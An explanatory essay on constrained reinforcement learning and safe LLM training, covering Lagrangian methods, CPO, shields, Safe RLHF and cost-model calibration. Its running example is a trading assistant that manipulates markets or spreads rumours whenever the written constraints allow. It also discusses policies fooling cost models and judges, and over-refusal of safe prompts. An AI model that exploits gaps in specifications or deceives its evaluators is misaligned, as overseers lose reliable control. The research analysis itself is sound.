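A zero duality gap guarantees that the right Lagrange multiplier gives the optimal value, but the agent may still choose the wrong policy. At a multiplier of 6, the trading assistant is indifferent between the aggressive plan and manipulation, so it might manipulate on 1% of mornings, on none or on all of them. It always manipulates at 5.9 and never at 6.1, so no fixed multiplier makes it choose 1%.

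*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more natural example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From a region, it can stay or return to base. From base, it must move to one of the two regions. If the robot always chooses between its two options with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the problem.

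Suppose the robot instead receives a reward of 1 per step at base and a fixed reward per step in each region. If one region's reward is higher, the robot never needs to visit the other. If both rewards are equal and below 1, it returns to base every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If both are equal and above 1, it stays in one region for good. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same total, so the reward doesn't determine which one to use. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the regions' rewards while the robot is in use, so that it moves on when it has neglected a region.

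### Setting a limit or a weight

A constraint amounts to a price, but the trouble with choosing the price directly is that its effect depends on everything else in the problem. Suppose the firm charges the assistant 10 for each manipulation, well above the 6 needed to deter it. If a change in the market raises the profit from manipulation to 50, the assistant starts to manipulate every morning, because the 40 left after the charge is still more than the 4 it earns otherwise. A budget of 0 would still rule out manipulation, and only the price that enforces it would change, from 6 to 46.

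Paternain and colleagues say that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem itself. *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning more generally, describes developers who want a network to keep 50% of its connections. Starting from penalties that keep 25% and 85%, they need five more steps to find one that keeps 50%, and each step can require a full training run. Tuning is much harder with several constraints, because the right weight for one depends on the others. Trying every combination of five weights for each of four constraints would take 625 runs.

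The designer states a constraint as a limit in its own units, such as kilowatt-hours or collisions per thousand journeys. The training algorithm then finds how heavily to penalise that quantity, raising the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this method to video game characters, with the designer specifying how often certain events should happen. It reports that hand-written rewards became much harder to get right as the desired behaviour became more complex.

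A weight is better than a limit if the designers know how much the harm matters relative to the reward. If the firm knew that each manipulation did 100 units of harm, it could subtract 100 from the profit for each one. The reward would then equal the true value, and the assistant would never manipulate. With a budget of 0.01, it manipulates on 1% of mornings because the penalty that enforces the budget is only 6. Limits suit designers who know how much harm is tolerable but not how to weigh it against profit.

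### What to limit

A budget of 0.01 per morning allows an average of 2.5 manipulations over a year of 250 trading days. The assistant can use them in different ways. A "scattered" assistant manipulates with probability 1% each morning. An "all-or-nothing" assistant makes one random draw at the start of the year and, with probability 1%, manipulates every morning. A "quota" assistant manipulates on two mornings every year and on a third in half of all years.

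| Assistant | Average per year | Chance of any manipulation | Average in the worst 1% of years | Most possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 2.5 | 92% | 7.5 | 250 |
| All-or-nothing | 2.5 | 1% | 250 | 250 |
| Quota | 2.5 | 100% | 3 | 3 |

All three earn the same average profit. If the state doesn't record the past, they also have the same occupancy measure, so any limit on expected cost allows either all of them or none. A year of daily manipulation might bankrupt the firm, but under the budget it is no worse than 250 separate mornings of manipulation. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and Saglam (2025) consider limits on expected values often insufficient for high-stakes uses for this reason.

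Limiting the average cost does give some protection. If the expected cost is at most $d$, the probability that the cost reaches $k$ is at most $d/k$ (Markov's inequality). A budget of 2.5 therefore limits the chance of 250 or more manipulations to 1%, which is exactly the all-or-nothing assistant's rate.

#### The probability of a violation

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. Only the all-or-nothing assistant, the most dangerous of the three, satisfies a 1% limit. An assistant that maximised profit under this limit would choose the all-or-nothing policy, because once it has manipulated the market in a year, further manipulation that year doesn't count against the limit.

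In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues recommend chance constraints for problems with a clear failure state, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle. If the collision ends the episode, the robot can gain nothing more after it.

Designers can also enforce a chance constraint by limiting the expected number of violations, since the probability of at least one violation is never higher than that number. But Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits are not equivalent. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 per year guarantees at most a 1% chance of any violation that year. It also rules out the all-or-nothing assistant, which meets the 1% limit but has an expected 2.5 violations.

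#### The worst tail

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. For a total cost $Z$, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, this gives the fourth column of the table. The scattered and quota assistants meet a limit of 10, but the all-or-nothing one does not. For a fixed $\nu$, the formula contains only an expected cost, but the agent must know how much cost it has already incurred, so Chow and colleagues add the running total to the state.

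Rare events make tails hard to measure, because a sample of episodes may contain none. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, find that estimates based on counting violations or on CVaR break down when violations are rare. They use the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost instead, which limit the probability of a cost of $m+t$ or more (for positive $t$) to

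$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

For a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 10 and a threshold of 100, the bound is 1.2%. It holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so it can be much higher than the actual probability.

#### Every episode and every state

The strictest limits must hold with certainty. If the limit is three manipulations per year, only the quota assistant meets it. *Saute RL* (2022) enforces limits of this kind by adding the remaining budget to the state. Here, that budget is the number of manipulations the assistant has left for the year.

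Tracking the remaining budget can take a lot of computation. If each step can add a different amount, the number of possible totals can double at every step, reaching about a billion after 30 steps. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when the total must stay within budget at every moment, even a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard to compute in general. Rounding the totals makes the problem manageable if the designers can accept a small overrun.

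In some tasks, the agent must avoid certain states altogether. It has to look ahead, because a fast car ten metres from a wall has not crashed but can no longer stop. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent learn how safe its future is as well as how much reward to expect. In tests on simulated control tasks, the trained agents almost never violated the limits. But if every available action carries some risk, no policy can satisfy an absolute limit.

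When the budget is 0 and the cost can't be negative, all these kinds of limit are equivalent, because the average cost can be 0 only if the agent never incurs the cost. The firm that bans manipulation completely therefore doesn't have to choose between them.

### Maximising within the limits

A constrained agent is still a maximiser. Suppose a fifth plan, spreading false rumours, has a profit of 9 and a hidden cost of 80. The plain maximiser does not choose it, because manipulation earns more. If the firm bans manipulation but gives rumours no written cost, the assistant spreads rumours every morning, and the plan's true value is −71.

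Tightening the budget for manipulation makes no difference, because the assistant no longer uses any of it. A quantilizer would avoid rumours if the traders never spread them, but the constrained assistant may choose anything the written constraint allows.

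## Training under constraints

When solving a linear program isn't practical, the agent has to learn by trial and error, and training has to find both a good policy and the right penalty weight for the constraint.

### The primal-dual loop

The most common method alternates between two updates. It improves the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Then it measures the policy's average cost per episode, $\hat J_C$, and adjusts the price:

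$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\hat J_C-d)\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the constraint limit and falls while the agent is below it, at a rate set by $\alpha$. In optimisation theory the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable, so this is called a primal-dual method.

Suppose the trading firm sets a budget of 0.01 and starts with a Lagrange multiplier of 0 and $\alpha=1$. In each round, the assistant finds the best policy for the current multiplier, which is manipulation when the multiplier is below 6 and the aggressive plan when it is above 6.

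| Round | Price before | Plan | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Manipulation | 0.99 |
| 7 | 5.94 | Manipulation | 6.93 |
| 8 | 6.93 | Aggressive | 6.92 |
| 102 | 5.99 | Manipulation | 6.98 |
| 103 | 6.98 | Aggressive | 6.97 |
| 202 | 5.99 | Manipulation | 6.98 |

From round 102 on, the assistant manipulates in one round out of every hundred. The average over all rounds is 1.6% after 1,000 rounds and 1.06% after 10,000, so it approaches the 1% budget. But each round's policy manipulates either every morning or never, so a firm that stops training at a random moment has about a 1% chance of getting a policy that manipulates every morning. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the price swing less, but the assistant still switches between the same two plans.

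Lu and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees for primal-dual training cover only the mixture policy, which is a random choice among the policies produced during training. Using the mixture requires storing all of those policies, and the one chosen may violate the constraints by a wide margin. Engineers therefore usually deploy the last policy, which the guarantees don't cover.

A neural network changes its policy gradually, but the swings can remain. Let $p$ be the share of mornings with manipulation, and suppose that training changes $p$ in proportion to the net gain from manipulating:

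$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,(6-\lambda),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\alpha\,(p-d).$$

As long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1, these are the equations of a weight on a frictionless spring. When $p$ exceeds the budget, the Lagrange multiplier starts to rise, but $p$ keeps growing until the multiplier reaches 6. By then $p$ is at its highest, so the multiplier rises past 6 and pushes $p$ below the budget. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say this lag causes the alternation between violations and excessive caution that researchers see in practice.

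The network can add further delay if it has learned to predict reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, because a large change in $\lambda$ then makes all its predictions out of date. Girstl and colleagues avoid this by predicting reward and cost separately and combining them only when the agent chooses an action.

### Damping the swings

PID control, a standard technique in engineering, sets the price from three terms. The integral term adds up past overspending, as the ordinary loop does. The proportional term responds to the current overspending, and the derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising. In the spring model, a proportional term changes the first equation to

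$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\big(6-\lambda-K(p-d)\big).$$

The new term acts as friction, so the swings die out and $p$ settles at the budget.

The engineers then have three strengths to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tested several values for the strength of the derivative term on a simulated car that pushes a box or presses buttons. Tasks like these commonly use a budget of 25 per episode.

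| Task | Derivative strength | Violation rate | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 50.6% | 35.3 | −1.37 |
| Push | 0.1 | 66.0% | 46.8 | −2.26 |
| Push | 0.01 | 67.3% | 34.7 | 0.15 |
| Push | 0.001 | 99.8% | 121.5 | −0.02 |
| Button | 1 | 99.9% | 114.3 | 0.21 |
| Button | 0.1 | 99.8% | 68.3 | −1.89 |
| Button | 0.01 | 99.9% | 89.7 | −0.69 |

No PID setting did well on either task, and the best setting for one measure was often poor on another. The paper proposes a rival controller, so there was little reason to search for the best PID settings. However, Zhang and colleagues also say that PID control often fails to beat the ordinary loop in practice.

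The augmented Lagrangian method adds a quadratic penalty to the usual charge. For an agent that is over budget, it maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\,\big(J(\pi,C)-d\big)-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(J(\pi,C)-d\big)^2$$

and then adds $\beta$ times the overspending to $\lambda$. The slope of the quadratic penalty is $\beta(p-d)$ in the trading example, so it provides the same friction as a proportional term.

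With $\beta=100$ and a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0, the assistant's best policy manipulates on 7% of mornings. This is over budget by 0.06, so the multiplier rises to 6, and in the next round the best policy manipulates on exactly 1%. With the multiplier at 6, the ordinary Lagrangian would leave the assistant indifferent between its two plans, but the quadratic penalty makes 1% the only best choice. One update is enough here because the assistant solves each round's problem exactly.

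In general, Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and of the budget after order $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates to the Lagrange multiplier. Including the work between updates, the method needs order $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations, so reducing the error tenfold could take a million times as much work. Faster methods exist for problems small enough to store a separate probability for every state and action, but this result also covers a simple kind of policy that generalises between states. The proof does not cover neural networks, though with them the method performed about as well as established ones on simulated robots.

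Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to diffusion policies in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* Inaccurate early cost estimates can make the Lagrange multiplier fluctuate, which distorts the objective that guides the policy's actions. The quadratic penalty smooths that objective without changing the optimal policy, and in their experiments it reduced violations while keeping returns competitive.

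### Constrained Policy Optimization

An earlier approach tried to keep every policy close to the budget throughout training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, limited how far each update could move the policy and checked the predicted cost before making the move. Their algorithm, CPO, starts from the current policy $\pi_k$ and solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\quad&\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]\\
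\text{subject to}\quad&J(\pi_k,C)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d\\
&\text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra reward the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi_k$, and $A_C$ is the same for cost. CPO calculates the Lagrange multiplier from scratch at each update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind changes in the policy. If no small step can bring the policy back within the cost limit, CPO makes an update that only reduces cost.

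The predicted cost can still be wrong, because it averages over the states that the old policy visits and the new policy visits slightly different ones. Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The prediction error is then at most $2\gamma\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation distance between the two policies' actions. That distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ (by Pinsker's inequality), which gives

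$$J(\pi_{k+1},C)\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_C=0.1$, the policy could exceed its budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Limiting the excess to 1 would require a $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow. Tangri and Calliess add that such bounds omit the error from estimating advantages and costs from samples.

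CPO did much better in the 2017 experiments than the bound suggests. It kept costs close to the limit on several simulated robots, while a primal-dual loop often over- or under-corrected. Fixed penalty weights were hard to choose. On a four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion. It introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards while they reach goals, press buttons or push boxes. The limit was 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The table averages results over 18 tasks and scales them so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the safety constraint, scores 1 on each measure. TRPO is another standard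 algorithm.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with primal-dual loop | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with primal-dual loop | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The primal-dual loop nearly met the budget but gave up most of the reward, while CPO kept most of the reward but far exceeded the budget. Ray and colleagues say CPO failed because of approximation errors in harder tasks. They also left out the 2017 version's safety margin, which penalised the agent further when a learned model predicted danger. Controlling the four-legged robot was too difficult for both primal-dual methods, which earned at most 5% of PPO's reward.

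### Benchmark results in 2026

Both methods are still common baselines, but neither reliably stays within its cost limit. On Safety-Gymnasium, a newer collection of similar tasks, *SteinGate* (2026) found that primal-dual versions of PPO and TRPO stayed above the limit, and that CPO's costs were close to it or above it.

The broadest recent comparison is a benchmark, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). It tested seven methods on eight simulated tasks, training each for 500 million steps and repeating the training ten times. In one task, a spider-like robot has to keep certain legs off the ground, one more at each difficulty level. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. No method was best across the tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remains largely unsolved.

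Some new methods do better in their own papers' tests. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of episodes violated the constraint when a car or a four-legged robot had to reach a series of goals. Counting the episodes that violate the constraint is a much stricter standard than averaging cost across episodes, since an agent whose average cost is exactly 25 may exceed 25 in about half of them. The method's rewards were also close to the highest in the comparison.

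*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found that changing the budget made little difference to the achievable reward in most of Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks. A good score on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a real conflict between reward and cost.

### Blocking actions

A penalty discourages harmful actions, but the agent can still take them. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state.

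If the number of states is finite, engineers can work out in advance which actions to block. They start with the set of all non-failure states, then remove any state in which every action might lead outside the set. They repeat this until no more states need removing. In each remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the system in the set, and the shield allows only such actions. For example, to prevent the trading assistant from building up a dangerous position, a shield could count consecutive mornings of aggressive trading and block the tenth.

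For machines that move continuously, reachability analysis finds the states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. If a car is heading towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop. The filter can let the policy drive freely until the car is 10 metres from the wall, then brake fully. Rao and colleagues warn that these last-moment interventions become jittery if the policy keeps trying to cross the boundary.

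A control barrier function acts earlier. It is a function $h(s)$ that measures the safety margin, and the filter limits how quickly the margin can shrink:

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\kappa\le1.$$

If $\kappa=0.1$ and the car has a margin of 20 metres, it must have at least 18 metres left after the next step. A margin that starts above zero therefore never drops below zero. The filter usually chooses the permitted action closest to the policy's original action.

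| Method | What the designers must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Every transition that could occur, but not its probability | The agent never enters a failure state |
| Reachability filter | The dynamics and the largest possible disturbances | No failure under any disturbance within those limits |
| Control barrier function | The dynamics and a function $h$ for which a permitted action always exists | The agent stays where $h\ge0$ |

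All three guarantees hold only if the agent starts in a safe state and the model is right. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, a filter designed for 5 lets the car hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. A filter designed for 2.5 is safe, but it starts braking 20 metres from the wall even when the road is dry. Cheng and colleagues note that designers usually don't know the largest safe set of states, so the agent often has to stay within a smaller one and earns less reward.

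Designers without a model of the environment can try to learn a separate penalty weight for each state. A single weight tends to make an agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to set the weights, but raising the weight in a dangerous state can also raise it in safe states nearby, which makes the weights oscillate more. They therefore combine the augmented Lagrangian with supervised learning, which moves each weight towards a calculated target. If training converges, it produces the best policy among those that never violate the constraint, but the agent can still violate the constraint during training.

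### Safety during learning

An agent can end up safe after doing a lot of harm in training. If each round of the trading firm's primal-dual loop lasted one real trading year, the assistant would manipulate the market on all 1,750 trading days of the first seven years before the penalty was high enough to stop it.

For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.025 means the average training episode met the budget. The rate can be the same for steady behaviour as for a few disastrous episodes among many safe ones. They also point out that standard methods that have no model or memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

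A shield with a correct model protects the agent during learning as well as afterwards. When the dynamics are partly unknown, a guarantee has to rest on some other prior knowledge, because an agent that knows nothing can't identify any policy as safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make three main assumptions:

- The designers have an approximate model of the dynamics and know a limit on its error.
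- At least one policy stays below the budget, with room to spare, under every version of the dynamics within that limit.
- The dynamics are smooth, and the random noise follows a normal distribution.

The algorithm draws many possible versions of the dynamics from a statistical model and allows only policies that meet a slightly tightened budget in all of them. If one version is close enough to the true dynamics, any allowed policy also meets the original budget in reality. New data narrows the range of possible dynamics, so policies with higher reward become available. The algorithm therefore requires each episode to be informative enough, but otherwise lets the agent pursue reward.

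Under these assumptions, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode, and the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget.

The number of versions needed can be enormous. If one version in 22,000 is close enough to the truth, about 66,000 draws give a 95% chance of including such a version. The chance that a version is close enough shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables, so doubling the number of variables would reduce it to about one in 485 million and raise the number of draws to about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer draws were enough in practice, and the method explored safely in simulation and on a real robot. For complex tasks, they replace the statistical model with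 a small group of neural networks, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

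## Where the constraints come from

Every guarantee for a constrained Markov decision process applies to the cost function as written, which is only a proxy for the harm the designers want to limit.

Suppose the trading firm's surveillance software flags nine in ten of the traders' manipulations and never flags the rest, which are of a subtler kind with a profit of 9. The written cost is then correct on 99.99% of the traders' mornings, but an assistant with a budget of 0 uses the subtle kind every morning, for a true value of −91. If the software instead missed one manipulation in ten at random, a budget of 0 would still prevent manipulation, and a budget of 1% would allow it on only 1.1% of mornings.

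### Moving the problem from the reward to the costs

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning just shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. A common reply is that it is easier for designers to name a few things that must not happen, and check whether they happened, than to describe everything they want.

There is good evidence that penalty weights are hard to choose when an agent must meet several requirements. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a game character trained to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The first method tested was to subtract a weighted penalty for each violation, with seven weights tried per requirement. With the marker requirement alone, many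 of the weights worked. With two requirements, 2 of 49 combinations gave a good policy that met both, and with all three, none of 343 did. The grid was coarse, so good weights may lie between its points, but a designer would have trouble finding them.

The researchers then set limits on how often each event could happen and let the training algorithm set the weights. These limits are also easy to check, because anyone can count how often the character is in the lava.

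However, when given five limits at once, the character met all five but made no progress towards its goal. It did the task only after a further constraint was added, requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. An agent can easily satisfy a short list of prohibitions by doing nothing useful, so designers may have to write part of what they want as a constraint too.

These experiments don't test whether the list of constraints is complete, because the researchers knew all the requirements in advance. Constraints remove much of the work of choosing weights, but designers can still leave out a requirement, as with the trading assistant that spreads rumours because nobody added a constraint against it.

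### Safe RLHF

No simple rule can determine whether a chat model's answer is harmful, so developers learn the cost function from people's judgments. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were the first to combine this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a refusal to explain how to commit a murder would rank below an explanation on helpfulness but above it on harmlessness.

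Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). This supports the idea that harm is easier to judge on its own, though about a third of the safety judgments still conflicted.

The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together train a cost model $C$, which should give positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. If $y_1$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one, the loss is

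$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The first term trains the model to rank the two answers. The other two terms set the boundary between harmless and harmful at zero, which gives the constraint a fixed threshold.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found that hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost and used a primal-dual loop to set the multiplier. This limit is much weaker. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero and one answer in ten is harmful. Designers can tighten the limit by requiring an average below zero.

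They applied the whole procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that produced harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. People also compared the models' answers head to head, and the resulting ratings correspond to the final model beating the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

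Those gains come from the whole procedure, including the new prompts. To test the multiplier separately, Dai and colleagues trained models with the cost weight fixed at one of seven values, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations of the answers, very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

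The cost model's mistakes limit what any multiplier can do. In the third round, it put 14% of test answers on the wrong side of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that training on comparisons also forces the model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost, and uses a plain safety classifier instead. Dai and colleagues had earlier tried using a classifier's scores as the cost, but found that they improved harmlessness much less.

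### Refusals and harmful answers

Later methods change different parts of Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the training loop to guarantee convergence for the last policy.

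Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, returned to the original demand that every answer be harmless. In theory, they give each harmful answer a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy never produces one. In practice, they edit the comparison data:

- If the preferred answer is harmless, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is harmful and the other is harmless, they swap the two.
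- If both are harmful, they discard the pair.

They then train on the edited pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a supervised method that needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier. An optional margin pushes harmless and harmful answers further apart.

The table shows how several methods did on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. The last column includes partial refusals.

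| Training | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer is harmful | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful answers, compared with 31 from Safe RLHF, but it refused 31 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Whether the extra refusals are justified depends on how bad the harmful answers are. SafeDPO's theoretical ban on harmful answers also does not hold exactly after training. On another test set, a cost model classified about 3% of its answers as harmful.

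Human raters in Kim and colleagues' study found that both methods made the model much less helpful. Average safety rose from 0.43 for the starting model to 0.93 for Safe RLHF and 0.94 for SafeDPO, while helpfulness fell from 0.87 to 0.50 for both. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, reported a gain in helpfulness. Kim and colleagues' own automatic scores conflicted with the human ratings in a similar way, and they attribute that conflict to different definitions of helpfulness. A polite refusal of a dangerous request is helpful under some definitions and useless under others.

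Constrained training may not need reinforcement learning. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) notes that supervised losses like DPO's can match, and often outperform, reinforcement learning with small changes to handle safety labels.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict less than one might expect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares Safe RLHF and training on the reward alone with a method that infers its constraint from preferences. The table shows how often each beat the starting model.

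| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| Inferred constraint | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Even the model trained without a cost term became more harmless. The two goals conflict much more directly for a robot that is rewarded for speed and penalised for collisions.

### A cost model with the wrong average

A reward model only has to rank answers correctly, but a cost model also has to get their average level right, because the multiplier responds to the difference between that average and the budget. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows how much this matters. If the cost model overstates the true rate of harm by $b$, a multiplier that settles between zero and its maximum holds the true rate at

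$$\text{true rate}=\text{budget}-b.$$

Han trained a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images, with limits of 10% each on harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. To enforce the limits, training used a separate open model's estimates of the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal. On harmless requests, its estimates of refusal averaged 18%, when the true rate was 2%. With that 16-point gap, meeting the refusal limit would have required a true rate of −6%, so the penalty for refusing kept rising. This pushed the vision-language model to answer requests in general, including harmful ones, which worked against the limit on harmful answers.

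The fix was to label a few hundred training answers and fit a curve that converts the scores into accurate rates. Han used the corrected scores for the penalties and budgets but kept the raw scores in the reward, where fine differences between answers are useful.

| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.1% | 3% |
| Original model, told to decline harmful requests | 5.0% | 25% |
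| Reinforcement learning without budgets | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets with raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The refusal figures come from only 100 questions, so small differences between them mean little. On a harder set of attacks not used in training, harmful answers fell from 28.9% when training used no budgets to 12.8% when it used the corrected budgets.

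Han also distorted the scores of a second, commercial cost model without changing their order. Cubing the probabilities, which turns 0.5 into 0.125, made harm look rare. The multiplier fell to zero, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, no fewer than without a budget. Raising the probabilities to the power of 0.3 made harm look common, and both multipliers rose to their maximum. A cost model can therefore rank answers perfectly and still make the budget meaningless.

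A second fault came from GRPO, the training algorithm, which usually divides the rewards for each prompt's answers by their standard deviation. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is harmful, the penalised reward for a harmful request is $1-(1+\lambda)p$. The differences between the answers' rewards and the standard deviation of those rewards both grow in proportion to $1+\lambda$, so the division cancels the effect of the multiplier $\lambda$. In three runs with this scaling, the multiplier rose above 3 while harmful answers stayed at about 10%.

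With the commercial cost model, a fixed weight of 2 did about as well as the budget (8.1% harmful answers against 7.6%). But Han had taken that weight from the peak of the budget run's multiplier. The weight at which the multiplier settled, 1.42, gave 12.0%, no better than no penalty. This suggests that a budget is mainly useful for finding a good weight. Dai and colleagues, however, found that no fixed weight they tried was good enough.

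All these failures come from errors that were present before the constrained training began. During training, the policy could also learn to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, much as models trained against a language model judge have learned to fool it with extra brackets. In one run with corrected scores, Han checked for a growing gap between the estimated rates and an independent judge's labels. The two stayed within three percentage points of each other from the 20th training step to the 80th and last. The run showed no sign of exploitation, but 80 steps is short. Safe RLHF's repeated rounds of new prompts and labels would make exploitation harder.

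### What OpenAI describes

OpenAI's account of safety training for GPT-5 uses the language of constraints but a different method. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the aim as being as helpful as possible within the limits of a safety policy. In the reinforcement learning stage, one model scores an answer's helpfulness $h$ and another scores its compliance with the policy $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

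$$r=h\,s.$$

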